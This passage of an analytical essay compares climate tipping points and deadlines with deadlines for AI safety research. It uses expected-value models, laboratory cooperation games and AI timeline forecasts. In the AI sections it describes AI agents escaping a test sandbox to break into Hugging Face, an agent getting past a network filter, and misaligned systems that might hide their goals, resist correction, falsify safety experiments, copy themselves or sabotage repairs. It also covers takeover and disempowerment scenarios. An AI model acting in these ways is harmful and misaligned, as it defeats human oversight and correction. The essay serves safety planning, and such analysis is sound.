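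Mike Hulme, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later told Grist that the 1.5 °C goal had been almost impossible from the start. His criticism is as much about that particular target as about deadlines in general, and an easier target could have led to weaker action.

The 2019 paper is a commentary that bases its forecasts of public cynicism and political overreach on argument and on research into how people behave when time or money is scarce. It does not measure how climate deadlines have affected public opinion or emissions. It also acknowledges that the deadline helped to create urgency, and cites the youth movement that grew up after the 2018 report. Its conclusion that deadline rhetoric is ineffectual and self-defeating therefore goes further than its evidence.

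Deadlines can also help governments coordinate. Many governments hesitate to cut emissions if they cannot see what others will do. A common date lets them compare plans and gives critics a regular opportunity to challenge weak ones. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each country must submit a new climate plan every five years, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming* explains. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest plans, but many submitted them later in the year, and a late plan was still useful. These deadlines are not predictions of when the climate will collapse, so the science is not discredited when one passes. It is harder to establish whether they change what governments do, and the latest plans are modest, which is not encouraging.

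### Physical thresholds

A tipping element is a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, that can shift into a different state. Its tipping point is the level of warming, or of some other pressure, beyond which feedbacks keep the change going. As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, for instance, it sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Changes past a tipping point are often irreversible on human timescales.

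Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence on where these points lie. Their estimates for three tipping elements are

| Tipping element | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0 to 2.0 °C | about 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8 to 3.0 °C | about 10,000 years, possibly as few as 1,000 |
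| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4 to 8.0 °C | about 50 years |

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* has since lowered the best estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs to 1.2 °C, which is below the warming that people have already caused. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), in *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026), says the world could reach up to eight tipping points before warming reaches 2 °C.

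The ranges are wide, and this changes what a tonne is worth. If scientists knew that an ice sheet would tip at exactly 2 °C, a tonne would matter to the ice sheet only if total emissions were going to end up within a tonne of that point. Everyone else's tonnes would make no difference to it. Since they do not know, each tonne has a small chance of being the one that crosses the threshold. Let J be the harm from tipping, and let f(S) be the probability, per tonne, that the threshold lies at total emissions S. The expected harm of one more tonne is then

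h′(S) + J × f(S)

where h′(S) now covers only the gradual damage.

To see the size of the added term, suppose that the Greenland threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C. This is a simplification, as the published range has a best estimate within it. A tonne warms the planet by 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C, so the chance that it crosses the threshold is

4.5 × 10⁻¹³ / 2.2 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

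or about one in five trillion. If tipping did damage worth $100 trillion today, an invented figure, the tonne would do about $20 of expected damage by this route. The true J depends very heavily on discounting, because most of the melting could lie thousands of years away.

On these assumptions, a sudden jump adds the same $20 to every tonne across the whole range. With a more realistic distribution, the amount would vary and would be largest where the threshold is most likely to be. It would fall to zero once the world had certainly passed the threshold, because further emissions cannot tip an ice sheet that has already tipped. Other elements with higher thresholds would still be at risk. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) describes how the tipping of one element can make another more or less likely to tip, and can change the global temperature.

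Only the expected harm is smooth. The actual harm still jumps at a tipping point, and almost every tonne will turn out to have played no part in that jump. Part of the harm from carbon dioxide is therefore a small chance of something very large, while the rest is gradual and nearly certain.

### Thresholds in the stock and thresholds in time

A tipping point set by temperature is a threshold in total emissions, so the date matters only because emissions add up over the years. If people stop emitting before the total reaches the threshold, it will never be crossed. A deadline passes whatever the total is. Suppose that a parliament will vote next March on whether to license a coal mine. A letter that persuades a member to vote against the mine is useful in February but of little use by April, however much carbon dioxide is in the air.

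Slow tipping elements do not fit neatly into either cumulative harm or a fixed deadline. According to *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (2026), a system does not always tip as soon as the temperature passes a critical level. Ritchie (2026) and colleagues consider coral reefs especially vulnerable because they respond fast. An ice sheet responds more slowly and may survive if the temperature comes back down soon enough. Norman Steinert, one of the review's lead authors, says in a statement from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO that limiting how long an overshoot lasts is arguably even more important than limiting its peak.

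An earlier mathematical result supports him, at least for simple systems. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2019), in *Inverse-Square Law between Time and Amplitude for Crossing Tipping Thresholds*, found that a system close to its threshold can escape tipping if roughly

height of the excess × (time above the threshold)² < a constant

where the constant is larger for slower systems. If an overshoot lasts twice as long, its height must be only a quarter as great for the system to remain safe. Real ice sheets are more complicated than the equations, so nobody should use this law to calculate a safe number of years.

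The date of a saving can matter more for a slow tipping element than for gradual damage. Removing a tonne in 2090 lowers the final temperature about as much as removing it in 2060, but leaves the extra warming in place for the thirty years in between. If the ice sheet becomes committed to melting in 2075, the later removal is too late to help prevent that. The world would have passed a real deadline, probably without knowing it, but the removal would still reduce the other harms.

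### Groups with a target and a time limit

Experiments in which groups must raise a set sum of money can test whether a known threshold helps people cooperate. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each of six players €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, each of them lost it all with a probability announced at the start.

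A player who gave an equal share would give €20 and keep €20 if the group reached the target. If the group failed, a player who had given nothing would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. In line with these incentives, five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%.

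Half the groups facing the 90% risk failed, even though the setup matched the deadline model with D and T both known. The failed groups fell only slightly short. Their members had given nearly as much as the members of successful groups, but this did not protect them.

The rules gave no reward for paying early, since a euro counted the same in the first round as in the last. Waiting lets a player see how much others will give, but it also signals to them that they may have to pay more. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulated populations of players in which successful strategies spread. Steady contributors lost out to players who gave nothing at first and made up for it later, especially when the risk was high. With real people, early giving can also be a signal. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave some players in a similar game more money than others. Successful groups tended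 to even out the difference during the game, with the richer players showing early that they would pay more. Letting players announce their intentions also raised the success rate considerably.

In these games everyone knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know it. Each of ten players had twenty chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to every player, and if the group contributed too few, each player lost €15. The players proposed a target, made non-binding announcements of how much they would give, and then contributed only once.

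When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, nearly all groups reached it. If everyone gives fifteen chips, a player who withholds one €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses €15, so nobody gains by giving less. The result was much the same when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The smoothing described above explains why. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowered the chance of loss by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the player who gave it, plus the 5 cents that every chip paid, but going beyond 100 required chips that cost €1. The ten players together gained €2 from each of these chips. The giver therefore bore the full cost for a tenth of the benefit, whereas a known threshold had made each player's contribution decisive. On these figures, a €1 chip repays its giver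 only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) did find that groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide.

The location of climate thresholds is so uncertain that fear of crossing them is unlikely to keep governments cooperating by itself. A conventional target such as 1.5 °C is more precise, but missing it carries no automatic penalty, whereas the players in the laboratory knew that they would lose their money. Governments therefore need some other reason to work together towards such a target, such as domestic law, trade measures or embarrassment.

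The experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how likely the world is to succeed. Six or ten people in a laboratory can watch one another and face equal losses within the hour. Governments answer to voters, differ enormously in wealth and exposure to the damage, and can renegotiate for decades. Most importantly, many of the people whom emission cuts would protect are not yet alive. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet et al., 2013) tested the effect of this by changing who benefited from success. When the reward went to a future generation instead of the players, every group missed the target.

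## What sets the deadline for AI safety work, and what late work is worth

Governments chose the 1.5 °C target, so people agree on what it would mean to miss it, but nobody has agreed on which event would make AI safety work too late. The deadline T could be the day a company finishes training a dangerous system, the day its own staff start using it, the day customers get it, or the day people lose the power to change course. The right choice depends on which harm the work is meant to prevent.

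### Four possible deadlines

Once a training run produces a capability, someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run the system elsewhere. Protection against theft therefore has to be in place before training ends. Training methods that give a system the right goals also have to be ready by then, because a system that has learned the wrong goals may hide them or resist correction.

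Companies often use a model internally before they sell it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and tools that monitor what they do with a company's computers need to be ready by the time internal use begins. Outsiders may not notice when this deadline passes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before external release.

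Public release is the deadline for safeguards against customers who would use a system to build weapons or break into computers. It is the easiest of these dates to observe, and a company can postpone it.

The point of no return is the date after which people can no longer influence the outcome, and it may come years before the catastrophe. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that this is the date to plan around, and gives three examples. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman system locked away because nobody knows how to give it the right goals, but rivals are about to release their own and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In the second, weaker systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians will not restrict them, while capabilities improve faster than safety. In the third, AI is good at little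 except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments and companies cannot take the danger seriously. In that case the point of no return comes before the dangerous capability, so researchers could finish a safeguard years before anyone trained the system that needed it and still find nobody willing to adopt it.

Some harms depend on AI spreading widely, which takes longer. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate, who might need anything from six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level. Work on unemployment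 may therefore still have years left after the capability arrives. Work on theft or sabotage doesn't have that extra time, because a system can do that damage from inside the company that built it.

### When AI can do AI research

Clymer and colleagues argue that strong autonomous research ability in AI "defines a natural deadline" for preparing safeguards against extreme risks. Once agents can do AI research, competition will push companies to hand most of it to them. People will then see less of how new systems are made, and an agent with the wrong goals could falsify safety experiments or start unapproved training runs. If the agents also speed up progress, dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than developers can test protections or governments can respond.

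The paper grew out of a two-day workshop whose twenty participants settled on two thresholds. The first is when agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power. The second is when agents can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about catastrophic risks and protecting their software against highly resourced attackers. The participants acknowledged that AI may never cross the second threshold.

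The definition of the automation threshold is precise enough to apply. A company has crossed it if giving up AI agents would cost more productivity than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. Suppose AI makes each person u times as productive. Giving up AI divides the company's effective labour by u, and dismissing half the staff divides it by 2, so the company has crossed the threshold when

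u > 2

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The true figure could be only 2 if they were exaggerating sixfold, which is possible because their answers came from interviews and informal polls, and measurement has given much lower numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites an earlier METR study of coding that found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these figures were too low because of how it recruited participants. Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

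Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. If so, some safeguards are probably late. Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that began when their paper appeared in spring 2025 would not finish before spring 2027. They describe the thresholds as a way to communicate about risk, and no company has to stop when it reaches one.

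### The lag between a result and its use

A research result protects nobody until a developer uses it. Someone has to find it, others have to check it, and engineers have to build it into real systems. The research deadline is therefore earlier than T:

research deadline = T − time to check − time to build in

Suppose checking takes six months and building takes a year (both figures are invented). If T is January 2030, researchers need the result by July 2028. A result from 2029 would seem early to the person who found it, but it would add nothing to W, the work complete by the deadline.

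The adoption lag depends on the kind of work. A company may be able to install a new monitoring tool within weeks, but a better training method can't be used until the next training run. Clymer and colleagues expect security against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. Ord estimates in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that a book takes about five years to have an impact, because its author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and then wait for it to be published and read.

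If late work is worth nothing, the lag reduces the expected value of a project to a fraction

P(T > finishing date + lag)

of what it would be without a deadline. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that the decisive changes will come within five years, so a book begun now would keep 80% of its value. On the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord reproduces, there is a 63% chance that they will come before the end of the next US presidential term in January 2033. Work that takes effect only then would keep just 37%. The same lag costs far more if T is likely to be soon.

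AI could also shorten the lag by helping to repeat experiments and write the software. But the people who most need to check safety work quickly may be unable to trust the AI systems that could help. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. If developers follow this advice, AI research could speed up while people still do much of the checking at human speed.

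### Forecasts of the date

AI timeline forecasts often disagree partly because they concern different events. Besides Ord and Kokotajlo, two groups published prominent forecasts in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys a standing panel that includes superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo also works.

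| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 |
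| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
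| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Ord chose his event because safety work has to produce results by the time it happens. In July he still estimated 2038, and he described the event to Wiblin as "the deadline for alignment" (alignment is the work of giving AI the right goals). He thinks there is an 80% chance that the date falls between 2029 and 2126.

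The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall chance that doesn't reach half until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The deadline for many safeguards probably comes well before the panel's date, because a system could automate AI research, or escape from the company that made it, without outperforming strong professionals in every office job. The panel's date may also be too late for the event itself. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

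The November update was mainly a response to METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace, which fits the figure Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

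Other people who took the report seriously drew weaker conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted METR's finding that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't use METR's evidence to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

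Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents evidence against the short forecasts, using data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there than in benchmark tests. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, so his findings and METR's could both be right about the companies they cover. Still, his findings make it risky to treat one company's acceleration as the pace of the whole field.

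The expected deadline moves as forecasters change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Revisions this large are a good reason to use a broad distribution, as Ord does, though the new evidence justifies putting more probability on the next few years than he did in March.

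### Work that comes after an irreversible loss

Work to prevent an irreversible catastrophe is worth nothing if it comes after the catastrophe. In the simplest case, AI with the wrong goals kills everyone or takes permanent control, after which nobody could use even excellent safety research.

Work that misses an earlier deadline can still reduce risk. Suppose a company starts using dangerous agents internally, and researchers finish a better way to monitor them six months later. The company has run a risk it could have avoided, but if people can still switch the agents off or change how they work, the new method can reduce the risk from then on. Someone who stops working as soon as AI crosses a capability threshold may therefore give up years too early, just as a person in 2020 could have given up on the 2 °C target too early.

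People may also lose their influence gradually, rather than all at once at a point of no return. Kokotajlo allows that the loss of control could take several years, and even that it may already have begun. If people's influence halved every two years, to use an invented rate, a safeguard completed four years from now would do a quarter as much good as the same safeguard completed today.

A sudden loss of influence at an unknown date can give the same expected value as a gradual loss. If there is a 25% chance that people will still have full influence in four years, the expected value of the safeguard then is also a quarter of what it would be today. But in the sudden case there is a 75% chance that the safeguard will do no good, while in the gradual case it will certainly do some. Saying that late work is "worth 25%" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which case they mean.

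### A deadline for each model

Companies keep training new models, so a safeguard finished too late for one may be ready for the next. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October 2026. At that pace, researchers who miss one training run won't wait long for another, but they also have less time to learn from one model before the next arrives.

An invented example shows how much a late safeguard can be worth. Suppose that five successive models carry risks of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of causing a final catastrophe, and that a safeguard removes the risk from every model that has it. Without the safeguard, the chance of getting through all five is

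0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.72

so the total risk is 28%. If the safeguard misses only the first model, the risk is 1%, and most of the benefit remains. If it arrives in time for the fourth model, the total risk is about 7%, so it still removes three-quarters of the danger. If it protects only the fifth, the risk is about 14%, and it removes half.

In this example, a delay reduces the safeguard's value only a little at first, then more with each model missed, because the risk doubles from one model to the next. If nearly all the risk came from the third model, a safeguard that arrived after that model would have almost no value, even with two more models to come. The example also assumes that the same safeguard works on every model. A method that depends on reading a system's reasoning, for instance, may fail on a later system that reasons in a form people cannot read.

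The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, was a missed deadline for AI safety work that still left room for correction. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and took steps to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated.

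Reliable isolation had to be ready before that test began, long before any sale to customers. It wasn't ready, and another company suffered a break-in as a result. But OpenAI could still contain the agents, tighten its controls and pause work that did not meet them. Improvements too late for July could therefore protect people from later systems, although they were incomplete. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run.

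OpenAI's repairs don't show that people will be able to repair larger failures. They were possible because people detected the attack within days and could still control the agents responsible. A more capable system might hide what it was doing, copy itself to computers that its developer could not reach, or sabotage the repairs. Past failures are also a biased sample, because people can look back only on the ones they survived.

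Even a run of survivable failures would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that there had been five similar incidents, an invented number, and that people had recovered from all of them. If each had carried a 45% chance of being final, the chance of surviving all five would be

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

or 1 in 20. Five recoveries would be surprising at that level of risk, but they could not rule out a chance of, say, 20% per incident, at which people would survive all five about a third of the time. And this calculation treats the next incident as no more dangerous than the earlier ones, which is generous if systems are becoming more capable. Smaller failures are still useful for showing engineers what to fix.

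### Harm that builds up

Some harm from AI may accumulate without any single failure that people would recognise as a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk arises when problems such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption interact and weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

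*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments and companies have reason to look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, has less to fear from a strike. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence government rules.

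Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes it hard to hold back from replacing people with AI, even if people notice the problem while they still have votes, property and perhaps AI systems that serve them well. A company or country that keeps people in roles that AI could do more cheaply may fall behind those that don't, so stopping the process could require a joint agreement. This mechanism is plausible, but neither they nor Kasirzadeh measure how quickly this kind of harm is accumulating. There is no equivalent of the TCRE for converting another year of AI use into a known amount of lost influence.

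As with the carbon stock, late work on accumulative harm can still prevent the harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a government lets AI decide who receives disability payments, and a law giving every applicant the right to appeal to a human official passes in 2035 instead of 2030. People who wrongly lost their payments in those five years were harmed, but the law can protect everyone who applies afterwards.

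Disempowerment can weaken the means of reversing it, whereas carbon dioxide already emitted does not make it physically harder to avoid emitting the next tonne. By 2035 the agency may have dismissed the officials who knew how to judge an appeal, and applicants may have less political influence to demand their return. Passing the law then would do less good than passing it in 2030, even for people who apply afterwards. If people lost enough influence, nobody could get the law passed, and a harm that had built up gradually would have become irreversible.

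## The chance that one unit of safety work makes the difference

Someone planning to spend next year on AI safety research doesn't know when the deadline will come or how much work the problem will need by then. She can only estimate the chance that everyone else's work will fall short by no more than the one unit she adds.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, is about problems that people need to solve only once and can't compare with familiar tasks. We may not know the cost of an economical fusion reactor even to within a factor of ten, whereas we can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, though that is also hard to do. As a rough test for whether a problem is of this kind, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% probability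 of containing the true difficulty.

He then approximates this ignorance with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of D the same probability between a lower bound x and an upper bound y. D is as likely to lie between 10,000 and 20,000 units as between 100,000 and 200,000, although the second range is ten times as wide. The chance that z units are enough is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit adds

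1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose that x is 1,000 units and y is 1,000,000 (both figures are invented). Then ln(y/x) is about 6.9, and each doubling of the total work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Once people have done 10,000 units, the next one adds about 1 in 69,000. After 100,000 units, it adds only a tenth as much, because the same 10 points now take ten times as many units to earn. (Each tenfold range in this example holds a third of the probability, so it assumes slightly more knowledge than Cotton-Barratt's test allows.)

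As with an uncertain climate threshold, the problem is still all-or-nothing, and only the expected result changes smoothly. Barbieri and Malueg credit Nitzan and Romano (1990) with the general point that, when people don't know the threshold for an all-or-nothing good, the probability of providing it grows continuously with their contributions.

In the example, an extra unit of safety work has some value at both 10,000 and 40,000 units, but someone who planned around a single best guess would miss this. The middle of the distribution is about 32,000 units. If they treated that as the true difficulty, they would conclude that an extra unit was useless at 10,000, because the total would still be far too low, and at 40,000, because the problem would already be solved.

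### Adding the unknown deadline

The total that matters is W(T), the work completed by the deadline. A unit of work finished this month can make that total large enough in 2036 when it would otherwise have fallen just short, even if researchers are certain that nothing they finish this month will solve the problem this month.

Cotton-Barratt added the uncertain deadline in 2015. With the log-uniform distribution, a unit finished at date t raises the chance of success by the sum, over every possible deadline T later than t, of

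p(T) / (W(T) × ln(y/x))

where p(T) is the probability of that deadline. This holds as long as W(T) lies between x and y. Here is an example with three invented deadlines and the same bounds as before:

| Deadline | Probability | Work complete by then | Chance added by one unit, if this is the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 14.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2036 | 0.4 | 40,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2046 | 0.3 | 160,000 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

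A unit finished in 2027 is in time for all three deadlines, so it adds

0.3 × 14.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.4 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in 165,000. A unit finished in 2032 would miss the first deadline and adds about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. One finished in 2040 can help only with the last deadline and adds about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. These are the values as someone sees them today. A person still doing research in 2032 would know that the 2029 deadline had not come, and would put the value of a unit that year at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

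The 2029 deadline has only a 30% probability, but it accounts for 72% of the value of the 2027 unit. If the deadline comes early, fewer people will have had time to contribute, so each unit makes up more of the total. One therefore can't apply the formula to the average amount of work. In the example, the average of W is 67,000 units, which would give 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, little more than a third of the right answer. Cotton-Barratt says to average 1/W instead.

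### Three ways to be idle

A unit of work is idle if the outcome would have been the same without it. It can be too late, because researchers finish it after the deadline. It can be unneeded, because other people's work is enough. Or the total can fall short even with it, in which case it is not enough. In the example, the probabilities are

| Unit finished in | Too late | Not needed | Not enough | Decisive |
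|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 1 in 165,000 |
| 2032 | 30% | 43% | 27% | 1 in 580,000 |
| 2040 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 1 in 3.7 million |

A unit of safety work has a more than 99.999% chance of being idle in every row, but different reasons for idleness call for different responses. Someone worried about being too late can choose a shorter project, or one that companies can adopt quickly. Someone worried that there won't be enough safety work in total could recruit other researchers or campaign for more funding. Being unneeded is much less regrettable, because the problem gets solved anyway.

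Outside the deadline model, unneeded work often has some value. Cotton-Barratt points out in an essay on the counterfactual benefits of research that extra work brings a solution forward if other people would have solved the problem later. If people do R units of work a year, one more unit brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. Suppose people had completed 5,000 units by 2027, another invented figure. They would need to do 2,500 a year to reach 10,000 by 2029, so an extra unit would bring a solution found in that period forward by about three and a half hours.

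For a malaria vaccine, that would mean three and a half more hours of protection for everyone at risk. For a safeguard against a single catastrophe, the extra unit is worth the safeguard's full value if the deadline falls within those hours, and nothing otherwise. The extra unit also frees someone else from doing the last of the work, but Cotton-Barratt finds that this benefit is small when the solution is valuable and far off.

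### If people knew more about the difficulty

The value of a unit depends heavily on the assumption that D has a log-uniform distribution. Suppose instead that D has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15,000 units and a standard deviation of 1,000. When the total is 10,000, an extra unit adds only 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the chance of success, because the problem almost certainly needs thousands more. At 15,000, it adds 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,500. At 20,000, it again adds only 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, because the work already done is almost certainly enough. The value rises by a factor of about 270,000 between 10,000 and 15,000 units, while under the log-uniform distribution it falls by only a third.

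Greater uncertainty about D can therefore raise or lower the chance that an extra unit is decisive. At 10,000 units, an extra unit is nearly 10,000 times as valuable under the wide distribution as under the narrow one. At 15,000, it is about a fortieth as valuable. McBride (2003) found a similar pattern in a model of people contributing to a shared good with an uncertain threshold. More uncertainty raises each person's chance of being decisive if the good is valuable enough, and lowers it if the good is worth little. This is because people contribute to a very valuable good until the total has passed the most likely thresholds, and a wider distribution puts more probability on thresholds that high. A laboratory experiment gave the prediction moderate support.

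People's beliefs about alignment suggest a wide distribution. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram with five levels of difficulty, including those of building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the Apollo level is still very possible and that we have seen little evidence against it. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. If a researcher-year costs $500,000, an invented figure, that would pay for 400,000 units. This is within the example's bounds, but far more than people complete by the latest of the example's three deadlines.

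*How hard a problem is alignment* also offers a much narrower guess, that the work might be about 10 to 20% done. If people had completed 5,000 units by 2027, and one takes the percentages as shares of the total work, D would lie between 25,000 and 50,000. The 10,000 units complete by 2029 would then certainly be too few, and the 160,000 complete by 2046 would certainly be enough. Only the 2036 deadline would leave room for one more unit to matter. With D log-uniform over this narrower range, the unit would add

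0.4 / (40,000 × ln 2) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

more than twice as much as before. It would add just as much if its author finished it in 2032 instead of 2027. The advantage of the earlier date in the main example thus comes entirely from the possibility that the problem is easy enough to solve by 2029.

Specific knowledge can also change the distribution. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that would certainly work after 100,000 units. D can't be higher than that, so much of the probability is concentrated at 100,000, and work near that total becomes very valuable. A project may also include a lot of routine work that nobody can skip, such as testing a safeguard on every system that needs it, in which case the first units have no chance of finishing the project.

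### A problem that may have no solution

The formulas assume that enough work will eventually solve the problem. In the discussion below his 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the value of the work by q, the probability that a solution exists. If the chance that the problem is impossible is 20% (again an invented figure), q is 0.8 and the 2027 unit adds 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The correction reduces the value of safety work by a large factor only if the problem is very likely to be impossible.

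Some researchers think that alignment is impossible in an important sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values are too poorly specified to serve as a target, and that nobody could give general guarantees even if the target were clear. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) derives a lower bound on the effort people and AI need to reach agreement, which implies that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks.

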